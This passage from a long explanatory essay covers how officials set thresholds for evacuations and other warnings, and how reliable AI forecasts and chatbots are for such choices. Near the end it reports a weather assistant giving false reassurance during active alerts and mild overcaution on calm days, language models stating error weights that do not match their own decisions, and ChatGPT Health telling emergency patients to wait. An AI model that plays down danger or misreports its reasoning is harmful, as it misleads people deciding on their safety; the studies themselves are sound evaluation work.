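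An official can include the cry wolf effect in the cost of a false alarm. Suppose one needless evacuation makes the county's next necessary one 5% less effective, so that it averts $19 million in losses instead of $20 million, and there is a one-in-five chance that a hurricane strikes while people still remember the false alarm. The false alarm then costs an extra $0.2 million on average, which raises c_FA from $2 million to $2.2 million and the threshold from 10% to about 11%. The effect would have to be many times larger to justify a threshold of 30%.

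Misses affect later behaviour too. In an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, described in Nautilus, people spent points on protection against extreme seasons. People who got many false alarms spent less on protection than those with more accurate forecasts. But people whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not there was a warning, because they stopped trusting forecasts of safety. So issuing fewer warnings won't necessarily restore trust, and some people will pay for protection they don't need.

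By 2017, US tornado forecasters were using a higher threshold for issuing warnings, which meant fewer false alarms but also more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. But his own study with Sutter found that false alarms and warning times had about equal effects on casualties, so forecasters could not save lives by trading one for the other. Lim and colleagues go further and advise forecasters to issue a warning when they are unsure about a tornado.

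### The economic cost of an order

The direct costs of an evacuation may matter more for the threshold than lost trust. Gellman, Hennighausen and colleagues (2024) note in *The Cost of Hurricane Evacuations* that there is little evidence on the size of these costs, and they estimate them from the movements of millions of mobile phones.

Kaplan (2026), in *The Mortality and Economic Impacts of Hurricane Evacuation Orders*, finds that counties with evacuation orders had fewer deaths than similarly affected counties without them. But their personal income, employment and number of businesses were lower into the second year, probably because people in wealthier neighbourhoods were slow to return. Kaplan then weighed the deaths averted against these losses for orders issued from 2016 to 2022. Benefits exceeded costs for only about a quarter of all orders, though by a wide margin for the largest.

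If such losses doubled the cost of an order in the invented county to $4 million, the threshold would rise from 10% to 20%, a much bigger change than the plausible cry wolf effect produced. If Kaplan had put a higher value on a life, more orders would have passed.

### Adding blame to the formula

So far the formula has included only costs to the public. An official also expects blame, which in the worst cases includes prosecution. Let b_FA be the blame the official expects after a false alarm and b_M the blame after a miss. The dollar value of each is the largest public loss the official would accept to avoid it.

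An official who counts both kinds of cost will order an evacuation when

(1 − p) × (c_FA + b_FA) ≤ p × (c_M + b_M)

The same steps as before give the official's own threshold:

p ≥ (c_FA + b_FA) / (c_FA + b_FA + c_M + b_M)

In the invented county c_FA is 2 and c_M is 18, in millions of dollars.

| Blame the official expects | Official's threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 2/20 = 10% |
| 6 after a false alarm | 8/26 ≈ 31% |
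| 18 after a miss | 2/38 ≈ 5% |
| 6 after a false alarm and 18 after a miss | 8/44 ≈ 18% |

Blame can therefore make an official too slow or too quick to act, and the public pays in both cases. Suppose the chance of a strike is 20%. An official who fears blame for a false alarm, and so has a threshold of 31%, does not order an evacuation. This costs the county $4 million on average, while evacuating would have cost $2 million. Now suppose the chance is 7%. An official who fears blame for a miss, and so has a threshold of 5%, orders an evacuation. This costs the county $2 million, while not evacuating would have cost $1.4 million on average.

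Blame doesn't distort the official's decision if it is proportional to the public's costs. In this county a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If the official also expects nine times as much blame for it, say 18 for a miss and 2 for a false alarm, the threshold is 4/40, which is still 10%. In the last row of the table, the official expects only three times as much blame for a miss as for a false alarm, and the threshold rises to 18%. AI advice might change b_FA and b_M by letting the official cite it after an error, but that is a separate question.

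Two officials with the same forecast can disagree without either being careless. As Hurricane Harvey approached in 2017, the governor of Texas said that people in Houston should "strongly consider evacuating", while the city's mayor told them to stay. Eggers and Shapira (2017) report in *Hurricane Evacuation Decisions Should Not Rest with Politicians* that the mayor cited the deaths in the evacuation before Hurricane Rita in 2005. He counted such deaths among the harms of evacuating, and he could also expect severe blame if he ordered another evacuation like that one. His decision alone doesn't show which mattered more to him.

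The same problem affects any attempt to infer an official's motives from a threshold. A mayor who evacuates at a 5% chance of disaster may fear blame for a miss, but a mayor who ignores blame and puts a higher value on lives could have the same threshold. Comparing elected mayors with appointed emergency managers who face the same costs and forecasts could help separate the two explanations.

### Which errors people can see

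People can only blame an official for an error that they notice, and some kinds of error are much easier to notice than others.

| Decision | Can people see a false alarm? | Can people see a miss? |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuating before a hurricane | Yes, when the storm turns away | Yes, when it strikes |
| Closing schools for snow | Yes, usually by the next morning | Yes, if pupils get stranded |
| Recalling a food | Seldom | Often, if investigators trace illnesses to it |
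| Jailing a defendant before trial | Almost never | Yes, if a released defendant commits a crime |

If a food agency recalls a batch of salad and nobody falls ill, either the recall worked or the salad was safe. Nobody finds out which unless testing continues. Hamburg's warning about cucumbers was found to be a false alarm only because laboratories kept testing and people kept falling ill. Similarly, a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court.

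In recalls and bail decisions, blame probably pushes officials mostly towards acting too readily, since they rarely hear about their false alarms. With evacuations, everybody in the county can see both a needless order and a failure to give one. So if research finds that judges detain too many people for fear of a visible mistake, that doesn't show that mayors evacuate too readily, and they might just as well be too slow.

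Even with evacuations, some errors stay hidden. When a hurricane strikes the coast, people may think a full evacuation was right, although residents of the inland half of the county could safely have stayed. An official who ignores a 30% chance of disaster makes a bad decision by the county's figures, but seven times out of ten nothing happens and nobody complains.

### Judging a decision by its outcome

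*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time. A mayor who follows the county's 10% threshold and evacuates at a 12% chance of a strike has decided correctly, but will look wrong 88 times in 100. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* showed that most evacuations have to be false alarms if officials are to miss few hurricanes. Officials judged by outcomes will therefore face criticism after most of their orders.

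The blame terms in the formula depend on this bias. If the public, the press and the courts judged a decision only by whether it was reasonable given the forecast, a mayor would expect no blame for evacuating at 12% if the storm turned away, or for not evacuating at 6% if it struck. The mayor could then ignore b_FA and b_M and use the public's 10% threshold. The Berlin court that dismissed the vegetable growers' claims came close to this standard, because it gave weight to the institutes' openness about what they did not know.

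*Hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an event was once we know it happened, makes this standard harder to apply. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, describe a malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed a cancer on an image. Defence experts argued that only someone who already knew where the cancer was could spot it, but the patient's side still won more than $800,000. Similarly, after a hurricane, the forecast track that came true can stand out on the map, though it was one of many the day before.

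Some evidence suggests that the public is fairer than this. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to describe a false alarm, about 41% described a warning that was issued for good reason but turned out wrong. About 35% described one issued without good reason, and some of them spoke of mistakes or lies. Many people therefore distinguish bad luck from bad judgement, although they might not judge a particular mayor fairly.

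Lim and colleagues also asked how people feel when a tornado warning turns out to be a false alarm. People reported much more relief and gratitude than during the warning, and about the same anger. An official who expects a furious public may therefore overestimate b_FA, at least when a warning only sends people to the basement for a few minutes, though people who lose three days' wages may well be angrier.

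A *defensive decision* is one that an official makes to avoid blame when a different choice would be better for the public. A mayor makes one by refusing to evacuate at 20% for fear of ridicule, or by evacuating at 7% for fear of an inquiry. *AWARE* (2025), a paper on delivering weather alerts to phones with poor connections, reports that alerting systems have often covered a wider area than necessary, such as a whole county, partly to manage liability. People outside the danger zone then get false alarms. If false alarms do make people ignore warnings, this practice also makes later warnings less effective. US rules now require phone alerts to match the target area to within about a tenth of a mile.

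### When smaller counties copy larger ones

*Trade-offs in a Tempest* (Dye, Eggers and Shapira, 2014) is the most direct study of how officials weigh these pressures in evacuations. Like the formula, it assumes that officials set their threshold by the harm they expect from each kind of error. That harm depends partly on *stakeholders*, the groups whose support an official needs, such as voters and local businesses. Their interests differ, since a hotel owner loses a weekend's income in a false alarm, while a family living on the beach has the most to lose from a miss.

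NYU Stern's *A Category 5 Decision* uses the evacuation decisions of Florida's 67 counties for eight storms that made landfall in the state in 2004 and 2005. From these data and a model, it draws five propositions about when officials make decisions that are not best for society. One concern is that smaller counties may copy a neighbour's decision so they can deflect blame if it turns out to be wrong.

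The formula shows why an official might copy a neighbour's decision. Imagine a small county with the invented county's costs. Its mayor normally expects blame of 6 for a false alarm and 18 for a miss, which gives a threshold of 18%. A large neighbouring county then orders an evacuation. If the small county follows and the storm turns away, both mayors were wrong, so the blame for a false alarm might fall to 1. If it stays put and the storm strikes, people will ask why it didn't follow its neighbour, and the blame for a miss might double to 36. The threshold falls to 3/57, or about 5%, although nothing about the storm has changed. By the same reasoning, the small county's threshold rises if the large county decides not to evacuate.

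A chain of counties could then all evacuate, or all stay put, based on one county's judgement, and residents might mistake this for independent agreement. The same could happen if many counties relied on one AI system, because they would share its mistakes and each could say that the others had decided the same.

Copying another county's decision can also be sensible. A large county may have better forecasting staff, and counties that share a road out may need to coordinate to avoid a traffic jam. Similar decisions therefore don't prove that officials were avoiding blame. The paper offers its ideas about blame as propositions for others to test, and its evidence comes from one state in two unusually busy seasons.

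The three researchers suggest making the decision process more transparent or giving the decision to a committee that represents several groups. Transparency would help people judge the reasoning as well as the outcome. A committee could protect an elected official from having to choose between the county's interests and re-election, but it could also make it harder to say who was responsible.

### Errors that the old method would not have made

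When an official starts using an AI system, people count its errors and also compare them with what would have happened without it. Lehner and Yeo, of the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit that does research for government, use the term *counterfactual miss* for a bad decision that would not have happened without the AI. The term also covers false alarms, so "new error" is clearer here.

Lehner and Yeo's opening example is Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In September 2023 a study found that its driverless taxis in San Francisco had far fewer accidents than comparable taxis with human drivers, and 94% fewer accidents in which the taxi was at fault. About a week later another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then dragged the person about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's licence, and about a year later General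 Motors gave up the business. Lehner and Yeo argue that one accident of a kind no human driver would have caused outweighed the statistics. The case is less clear than they make it, because the state also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

Lehner and Yeo's main argument is a calculation about AI that helps doctors detect cancer. In 1,000 invented patients, a doctor using the AI finds 25 cancers they would have missed alone and misses 10 they would have found alone. The AI also prevents 90 false positives and causes 70 new ones. Patients as a group are better off on both counts. Lehner and Yeo score the outcomes and get an average of 0.40 per patient with the AI, against 0.18 without it.

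They then add the consequences for the clinic if anyone finds out that the AI changed the diagnosis. The clinic reviews a case when it learns that the doctor missed a cancer, so they assume an 80% chance that the AI's part in a new miss comes to light. Each such case loses the clinic 30 points through lawsuits and reprimands. Nobody reviews a correct diagnosis, so the AI gets credit for only 1% of the cancers it helped to find. These consequences lower the clinic's average by about 0.25, leaving it at 0.15, which is less than the 0.18 it had without the AI. Patients would gain from the system, but it would be rational for the clinic to reject it.

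The same can happen with hurricanes. Suppose 100 hurricanes strike counties that use a new AI system, and the old method would have missed 20 of them. The AI misses only 12, but the old method would have caught five of those. Five mayors will have to explain why they trusted the AI. In 13 other counties, people will get out in time because of the AI, but hardly anyone there will know that the old method would have missed the storm.

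Blame for new errors can also push officials to act on an AI's warnings but ignore its reassurances. In one of Lehner and Yeo's simulations, the doctor accepts the AI's confident findings of cancer but ignores its confident all-clears. This almost removes the penalty for new errors while keeping much of the benefit to patients. A mayor doing the same would let an AI forecast trigger an evacuation but never cancel one, which would protect the mayor from new misses but cause more false alarms. The simulation treats a false alarm as about a tenth as bad as a miss, and a county should not assume the same ratio when 100,000 people have to leave home.

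Lehner and Yeo acknowledge that all these scores are invented, and their result depends on the heavy penalty for a new miss. When they halved that penalty in a simulation where the AI explains its reasoning to the doctor, using the AI became worthwhile for the clinic as well as for the patients. Their paper shows how an institution could rationally reject a better system, but not how often this happens.

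Whether the old method is still running also affects which new errors come to light. Lehner and Yeo imagine a new algorithm replacing an old one in parole decisions. If the new algorithm recommends releasing someone who then commits a serious crime, reporters can check whether the old one would have kept that person in prison. If it keeps someone in prison whom the old one would have released, nobody learns what that person would have done. So all the news about the new algorithm will be bad, even if it is more accurate. If the parole board sees both recommendations for every case, the old algorithm's errors become visible too.

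The National Hurricane Center publishes its own forecast for every storm, and anyone can compare it afterwards with the tracks that AI models predicted. This leaves a public record of the cases where the AI was right and the official forecast was wrong. A county that switched off its old flood model after adopting an AI system would have no such record.

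## How reliable are AI estimates of rare dangers?

Hurricanes are the easiest of these dangers to test AI on, because the National Hurricane Center publishes a yearly comparison of its own forecast errors with those of the main computer models. These errors show how far off forecasts usually are, but not whether a stated 10% chance of a strike comes true one time in ten, which a mayor who acts at a 10% chance needs to know.

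### Hurricane tracks and winds

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compare the average errors of the official forecasts for 2025 with those of Google DeepMind's model, in nautical miles for the storm's position and in knots for its strongest wind.

| 2025 forecasts | Official | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic position, 2 days ahead | 49 | 41 |
| Atlantic position, 5 days ahead | 169 | 173 |
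| Eastern Pacific position, 2 days ahead | 41 | 39 |
| Eastern Pacific position, 5 days ahead | 112 | 87 |
| Atlantic wind, 2 days ahead | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| Atlantic wind, 5 days ahead | 20.4 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific wind, 2 days ahead | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| Eastern Pacific wind, 5 days ahead | 14.2 | 16.7 |

DeepMind's model and the official forecast both did well. For comparison, a simple formula that uses only the storm's present motion and how past storms moved missed Atlantic positions by 191 nautical miles at two days. DeepMind's model was usually better on position, while the official forecast was as good or better on wind. The official forecasters could see DeepMind's output for most of the season, so the table doesn't compare the model with people working without it.

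The samples are small. The five-day Atlantic averages come from 59 forecasts of at most 11 storms, because the centre issues a new forecast for each storm every six hours.

DeepMind's lead in forecasting storm position grew in 2026. Its five-day track errors up to 6 September were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones, according to figures that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane centre, gave to Local 10. The two were about equally accurate on wind, and a program that blends several models and corrects their known biases beat both. But NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reports that the Atlantic had only one hurricane that year, Isaias, in October, so the Atlantic part of Franklin's figures includes no hurricanes.

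Hurricane Isaias shows how a better track forecast can help officials decide where to evacuate. Physics-based models, which calculate the weather from equations, at first forecast a path towards southeastern Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, after Florida's governor had ordered evacuations in seven counties there (ABC News, *Hurricane Isaias prompts evacuation orders for Florida, Alabama counties*, 2026). If officials had relied only on the early physics-based forecasts, they might have raised a false alarm in Louisiana and failed to warn Florida.

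The older models were also wrong about the timing. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that sets of physics-based forecasts from Europe and the United States put landfall a full day or more too late. An emergency manager who counted back 30 hours from that landfall would have started the evacuation with about six hours left. DeepMind's model predicted the time to within a few hours, three days ahead. The analysis comes from HurriLab, a weather company. Its founder, Wallace Hogsett, has a stake in the success of AI models because he led their adoption at the hurricane centre before leaving this year. The centre's director, Michael Brennan, agreed that DeepMind's model was best on Isaias's track, but told Meszaros that it did worse than the centre's own blend of models on the storm's strength.

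AI forecasts can also change sharply from one run to the next. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track swung back and forth before settling further east, while the official forecast moved east gradually. DeepMind's average error was still lower. Local 10 explains that the hurricane centre accepts some loss of accuracy in exchange for consistency, because officials have to make expensive decisions from each update. A mayor using a 10% threshold might see estimates of 8%, then 14%, then 7%, and would do better to wait for a trend if there was time.

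### From many forecasts to one probability

The table shows the errors in a single best guess for each storm. To get a probability, forecasters run a model many times, with slightly different starting conditions or small random changes during each run, and use the share of runs in which the danger occurs.

The count can be inaccurate with too few runs. If the true chance is 10%, 50 runs will usually give an estimate between 2% and 18%, while 1,000 runs will usually give one between 8% and 12%. The runs may also not resemble the range of things that could really happen, and adding more of them doesn't help with that.

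A standard check for the second problem is to sort the runs by a quantity such as wind speed and note where the real value falls among them. With 49 runs there are 50 possible positions, including below the lowest run and above the highest. If the ensemble is well calibrated, each position is equally likely, so the real wind should fall outside the range of the runs about 4% of the time. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) applied this check to recent AI ensembles in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* and found calibration errors.

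The same study shows how much better AI ensembles have become at predicting where a storm will go. Chalumeau and colleagues turned each set of predicted positions into a probability map and scored it by how much probability it gave to the storm's actual position. On 41 storms from 2025, a general weather model called FGN, also from Google DeepMind, beat Europe's physics-based ensemble about 90% of the time. The test left out 12 other storms because too few of the runs had picked them up, so it is weaker evidence about the storms that were hardest to foresee.

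The results were worse for wind. FGN and another AI model, GenCast, underestimated the strongest winds in forecasts for the first several days, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference data. Underestimating winds lowers the estimated probability of dangerous ones. Suppose 8 of 100 runs bring hurricane-force winds (64 knots or more) to a county and another 6 bring between 58 and 64 knots. The estimate is 8%, which is below the invented county's threshold. If the model's winds are 10% too weak, those 6 runs should count as well, which raises the estimate to 14% with no change in the storm's track, and the county should evacuate.

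The hurricane centre instead bases its forecast cone on its own past errors. Forecasters draw circles around the predicted track, sized to hold two-thirds of the official errors from the past five years. In 2026 the circle for three days ahead had a radius of 95 nautical miles, compared with 179 in 2007. The cone is likely to be about right on average, but its circles are the same size for every storm in an ocean, whereas an ensemble can show that one storm's track is less certain than another's. When Europe's physics-based ensemble forecast Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, its tracks separated into several clusters, which neither an average track nor a standard cone would show.

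### Misses and false alarms

Average errors also don't show the mistakes that matter most to an official. A wind forecast that is off by 12 knots on average might be off by 12 every time, or it might be nearly perfect until a storm suddenly strengthens and then be badly wrong.

Hurricane forecasters call an increase of at least 30 knots within 24 hours *rapid intensification*. It happened 23 times in the Atlantic in 2025, and official wind errors three to five days ahead were 40% to 50% above the recent average. To score these forecasts, Cangialosi and colleagues divide the hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. For example, if forecasters predicted 15 cases, of which 10 happened, and missed another 10, they would score 10 out of 25, or 40%. From 2023 to 2025 the official forecasts scored higher than the computer models and caught more cases, though they still tended to predict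 too little strengthening. DeepMind's model was available only in the last of those three seasons, so the comparison is mainly with older models.

This score counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which suits a forecaster but not a county where a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A model that catches more cases but raises many false alarms could score lower and still be better for the county.

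Studies that look only at disasters can't measure false alarms. Chalumeau and colleagues chose storms that had reached hurricane strength and found that on average 79% of runs from FGN, an AI model, contained the storm, against 66% for the physics-based ensemble. These figures measure how often the runs missed a storm, but a model that predicted a hurricane every week would also do very well on this test. The researchers point out that a fair check of such probabilities needs cases where no storm formed.

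Plain accuracy, the share of days a model gets right, is misleading too. Officials usually close beaches on the strength of a water sample, but the bacteria take about a day to grow in the laboratory, so the result describes yesterday's water. A model could estimate today's level from rainfall and tides. Suppose a beach has 5 unsafe days in a 100-day season, and a model recommends closing it on 8 days, 3 of them unsafe. It is right on 93 days. A model that always calls the water safe is right on 95 days but misses every unsafe one. If a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, the first model's 2 misses and 5 false alarms are equivalent to 23 false alarms, and the second model's 5 misses to 45. A beach manager should therefore ask a supplier how many misses and false alarms the model produces at the manager's own beach, because a model that works where storm drains cause the pollution may fail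 where the cause is something else.

### Why a 5% forecast is hard to check

Suppose an AI model gives a county a 5% chance of a strike each time a certain kind of storm approaches, and the true chance is 10%. If the county acts when the chance reaches 8%, the error would lead it not to act when it should. It could take many storms to detect the error.

Statisticians commonly design such a test so that it wrongly condemns a sound forecast 5% of the time and catches a bad one 80% of the time. The number of forecasts needed is then

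n = (1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90))² / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 185

The two square roots measure how much the results scatter by chance when the true rate is 5% and when it is 10%. The 1.96 and the 0.84 come from the designer's choice of a 5% significance level and 80% power. The denominator is the square of the gap between the two probabilities, so small gaps take many cases to detect.

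If a 5% forecast is correct, about nine of 185 storms should strike, compared with 18 or 19 if the true rate is 10%. The test rejects the 5% forecast if 16 or more strike. A county that sees one such storm a year would need 185 years to complete the test. After 20 storms, the chance of no strikes is 36% if the true rate is 5% and 12% if it is 10%, so even 20 years without a strike is weak evidence that the forecast is right.

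It takes only about 53 forecasts to tell a 5% risk from a 15% risk, but nearly 1,000 to tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk. Officials who act on very low probabilities most need to know whether those estimates are right, but they are the least able to check them.

Pooling forecasts for many counties helps test a model's reliability, but less than the same number of independent forecasts would. If 20 neighbouring counties each have a 5% chance of being struck by the same storm, it will probably hit several of them or none, so they add much less information than 20 separate storms. Pooling also assumes that the model is equally reliable everywhere. A model could be well calibrated for the Atlantic coast as a whole and still give probabilities that are too low for one bay.

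The hurricane centre has long records for a related question, whether a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical storm. Its human forecasters give each patch a probability in steps of 10%, and in 2025 they did so 664 times in the Atlantic. Their two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, but their seven-day probabilities between 10% and 30% were too low, so storms formed more often than forecast. Data for 2023 to 2025 show the same tendency at most probabilities. This error is fairly harmless once people know about it, because they can read a seven-day 20% as somewhat higher. They can't make that correction for an AI model whose record is too short to reveal the bias.

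Forecasts of hazards that recur often are much easier to check. A beach model that makes daily forecasts could collect 185 comparable ones in a few summers. A river model also makes daily forecasts, but most of them concern ordinary flow. A flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year has about a 60% chance of not appearing in a 50-year record, so a river model's good daily scores are little evidence of how well it predicts the flood that would make a mayor order an evacuation.

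### Dangers unlike the training data

AI weather models learn from past weather, which includes very few extreme events. Chalumeau and colleagues cite an estimate that tropical cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. Earlier studies found that AI models had serious trouble predicting record-breaking weather and severe cyclones.

Their own results partly ease this worry. The two AI models they tested on 2025 storms beat the physics-based ensemble by a wider margin around cyclones than over the world as a whole, whereas models that had learned only ordinary weather would be expected to do the opposite. An extreme storm may also be easy to track. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official track errors shrink as storms get stronger. Four days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in 2025 as a Category 5 storm, the official track forecast was off by only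 11 nautical miles, according to NOAA slides, and over the storm's life DeepMind's model was as good or slightly better.

A more serious problem is that some AI models underestimate the strength of extreme storms, partly because of their training data. FGN and GenCast learned mainly from a reconstruction of past weather in which cyclone winds are too weak, and further training on better data didn't remove the bias. The European weather centre's AI model had a worse bias. In 2025 its wind forecasts were less accurate than a simple formula based on past storms, according to Local 10. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms, but it applies only to the model's single forecast, so the ensembles used to estimate probabilities are still biased. DeepMind's hurricane model largely avoids the problem, probably because it also learned from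 the records of thousands of individual storms.

Any correction learned from past storms depends on future storms resembling them, but climate scientists expect a larger share of cyclones to be intense as the world warms. Local changes can matter as much. A river model trained before developers paved over a valley may predict too little water after heavy rain.

Michael Lowry, the meteorologist who wrote the Isaias analysis, told Meszaros that AI models are updated within months or even weeks, while physics-based models are updated once a year at best. An update may improve the forecasts, but the record collected so far is then for an older version. Developers can test the new version on past storms if it wasn't trained on them. Chalumeau and colleagues chose their test years with this in mind.

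Forecasters can sometimes trace a physics-based model's bad forecast to a cause. Lowry said of the AI models, "We don't know why they might get a forecast right", and added that the same is true of wrong forecasts. This makes it harder to tell in advance when a model with a good record will get a storm wrong, and it makes that record more important.

### General AI systems in forecasting contests

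If no specialised model exists for a danger, such as an outbreak of food poisoning, an official might ask a general AI system how likely it is. The best evidence on how such systems estimate probabilities comes from contests to forecast public events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best *bots*, programs that use language models to produce forecasts. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

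In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and only 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is a statistical tie, because two equally good teams would differ by at least that much 93.5% of the time by chance. The four best individuals were still all professionals. A team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind, so the result for the best ten doesn't apply to chatbots in general.

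Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot led the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that enters such contests, but a year earlier he wrote that language models could not compete with the best people. AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places. The autumn cup (Metaculus, 2026) runs until 1 January 2027, so it has no final result yet.

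These scores reward good probabilities, so they are more relevant to officials than tests of knowledge. But they are averages over many kinds of question, which makes them a poor measure of accuracy on small probabilities. The spring contest had 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus. If a tenth of them had drawn forecasts near 5% (a share invented for illustration), that would be about 30 cases, far fewer than the 185 needed to tell 5% from 10%. The questions also have clear wording and a date by which the answer is known, while an official in the first days of an outbreak may not know which food to ask about.

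### A weather assistant with and without alerts

A general AI system can also be wrong because it lacks current information. Fadurudeen built a weather assistant and, while testing it during a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, noticed that a version without access to official alerts reported that there were none. To find out how often this happens, he recorded real conditions and alerts in October 2026 and replayed them to the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 117 cases included 69 with an active alert, 32 American locations with none, and 16 places abroad that the US alert service doesn't cover.

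Given a neutral prompt without the alerts, the model gave *false reassurance*, describing calm, in 26 of the 69 alert cases (37.7%). It gave advice about the wrong hazard in 19, played the alert down in 7, and dealt properly with the real danger in only 17. None of the faulty answers flatly denied that an alert existed, as the Tucson answer had, but they could still mislead someone deciding whether to leave home.

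Telling the model to admit that it couldn't see live alerts did not help. Only 12 of the 69 answers included the admission, and 44.9% gave false reassurance, an increase that could be due to chance. Giving the model access to the alerts eliminated false reassurance. When Fadurudeen asked the model only how to prepare in a given place, with no other instructions, it always asked what the user was preparing for, which is safe but not much use during a warning.

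On the quiet days, the model instead tended to overestimate the danger. With alerts and a neutral prompt, it reported some severity in 87.5% of the 32 cases, but nearly always "minor". Only one case reached "moderate", compared with 15 without alerts, so the 87.5% mostly reflects mild overcaution. That would still matter in a system that messaged residents for any severity above "none".

The prompt greatly affected the false alarm rate. Fadurudeen took the developer's one-sentence instruction for quiet days, which tells the model not to invent urgency, and added it to the neutral prompt. False alarms fell from 87.5% to 31.3%. Removing the sentence from the developer's prompt raised them only from zero to 3.1%, so something else in that prompt was also preventing them. An agency can't rely on a language model's false alarm rate from someone else's test, because a different prompt may give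 a very different rate with the same model and the same weather.

The study found by accident that all ten tsunami warnings in an early version of its data were tests. The assistant's software didn't check for tests and could have presented one to a user as a real warning. The same risk applies to any system that reads official alerts.

The pilot tested one model, and Fadurudeen was the only rater. His first pass found false reassurance in 9.1% of the full assistant's answers. He then rewrote the categories for judging answers, and the figure fell to zero. He disclosed this and applied the new categories to every answer, but another rater might have defined them differently. The automatic check he tried was not a reliable substitute, because it caught only 4 of the 57 cases of false reassurance he found by hand.

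The data are also probably missing short warnings, because the computer that recorded the alerts was asleep for 77% of the four days. They include no alerts of extreme severity, and almost none for tornadoes, hurricanes, heat or wildfires. The study shows that a language model without access to alerts can make a dangerous day sound calm, but not how often that would happen as a hurricane approached.

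## Does a language model's advice follow from its own probabilities?

A language model can give an official bad advice about evacuating for two reasons. It may misjudge the chance that disaster will strike, or it may judge that chance well but misjudge how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed disaster. The advice alone doesn't show which happened. In Fadurudeen's weather test, a one-sentence instruction cut false alarms. The instruction may have changed the assistant's estimate of the danger, or how much evidence the assistant needed before raising an alarm. We can't tell which, because the test didn't ask for a probability.

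### Inferring the costs behind the advice

To compare a model's advice with its own probabilities, researchers can describe a situation and ask only how likely the danger is. In a new conversation, where the earlier answer can't influence the model, they describe the same situation and ask only what to do. After repeating this for many situations, they look for the probability at which the advice switches.

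Suppose a model gives five storms a 2%, 4%, 6%, 12% and 30% chance of striking the invented county. It advises staying put at 2% and 4%, and evacuating at 6% and above. Its threshold is therefore somewhere around 5%, and the threshold formula, turned round, gives the cost ratio:

c_M / c_FA = (1 − threshold) / threshold = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19

The model gives advice as if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The county considers a miss only 9 times as bad, so the model will recommend some evacuations that the county's ratio doesn't justify.

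Real answers are messier, because a model may recommend evacuating at 4% on one occasion and staying put at 6% on another. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, developed the method on medical diagnoses and allowed for this inconsistency. They assume that a model chooses an action more reliably the more that action saves. In the county's terms, with p as the model's stated probability,

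log odds of "evacuate" = p × c_M − (1 − p) × c_FA

The right-hand side is the average cost of wrongly staying put minus the average cost of wrongly evacuating. It is zero at the threshold, where the model is equally likely to give either answer. A computer then searches for the costs that best fit the model's answers. Only their ratio is meaningful, because multiplying both by ten would make the choices more consistent without moving the threshold.

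The method depends on the stated probability because the same advice to evacuate can have different explanations. The model may assign a low probability to a strike but treat a miss as far worse than a false alarm, or assign a high probability and treat a miss as only slightly worse. If the decision is based on a probability other than the stated one, the inferred ratio will be wrong. When the researchers added random errors that moved the probabilities by about 10% on average, the typical inferred ratio changed by at most 2.5%. Random errors largely cancel out, however, so consistently overstated probabilities would distort the ratio more.

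When researchers in the diagnosis study asked models how much worse a missed illness was than a false diagnosis, the models often gave higher ratios than those inferred from their decisions. The reported ratios predicted 24% to 60% of the models' decisions, depending on the model and on how the researchers asked, while the inferred ratios predicted 61% to 82%. An official who asks a chatbot how it weighed the errors may therefore get a sensible answer that doesn't match how it actually weighed them.

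### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

The most detailed use of the method began with a worrying test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. According to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a news release from the hospital group Mount Sinai, its researchers wrote 60 descriptions of patients, and three physicians decided how urgent each case was. The researchers then presented each case in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race or adding someone who played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

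In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the paper in Nature Medicine, the service told 52% of the patients with clear emergencies to wait. For example, it told people with impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its explanations often mentioned the dangerous signs but reassured the patient anyway, which suggests that lack of medical knowledge was not the whole problem.

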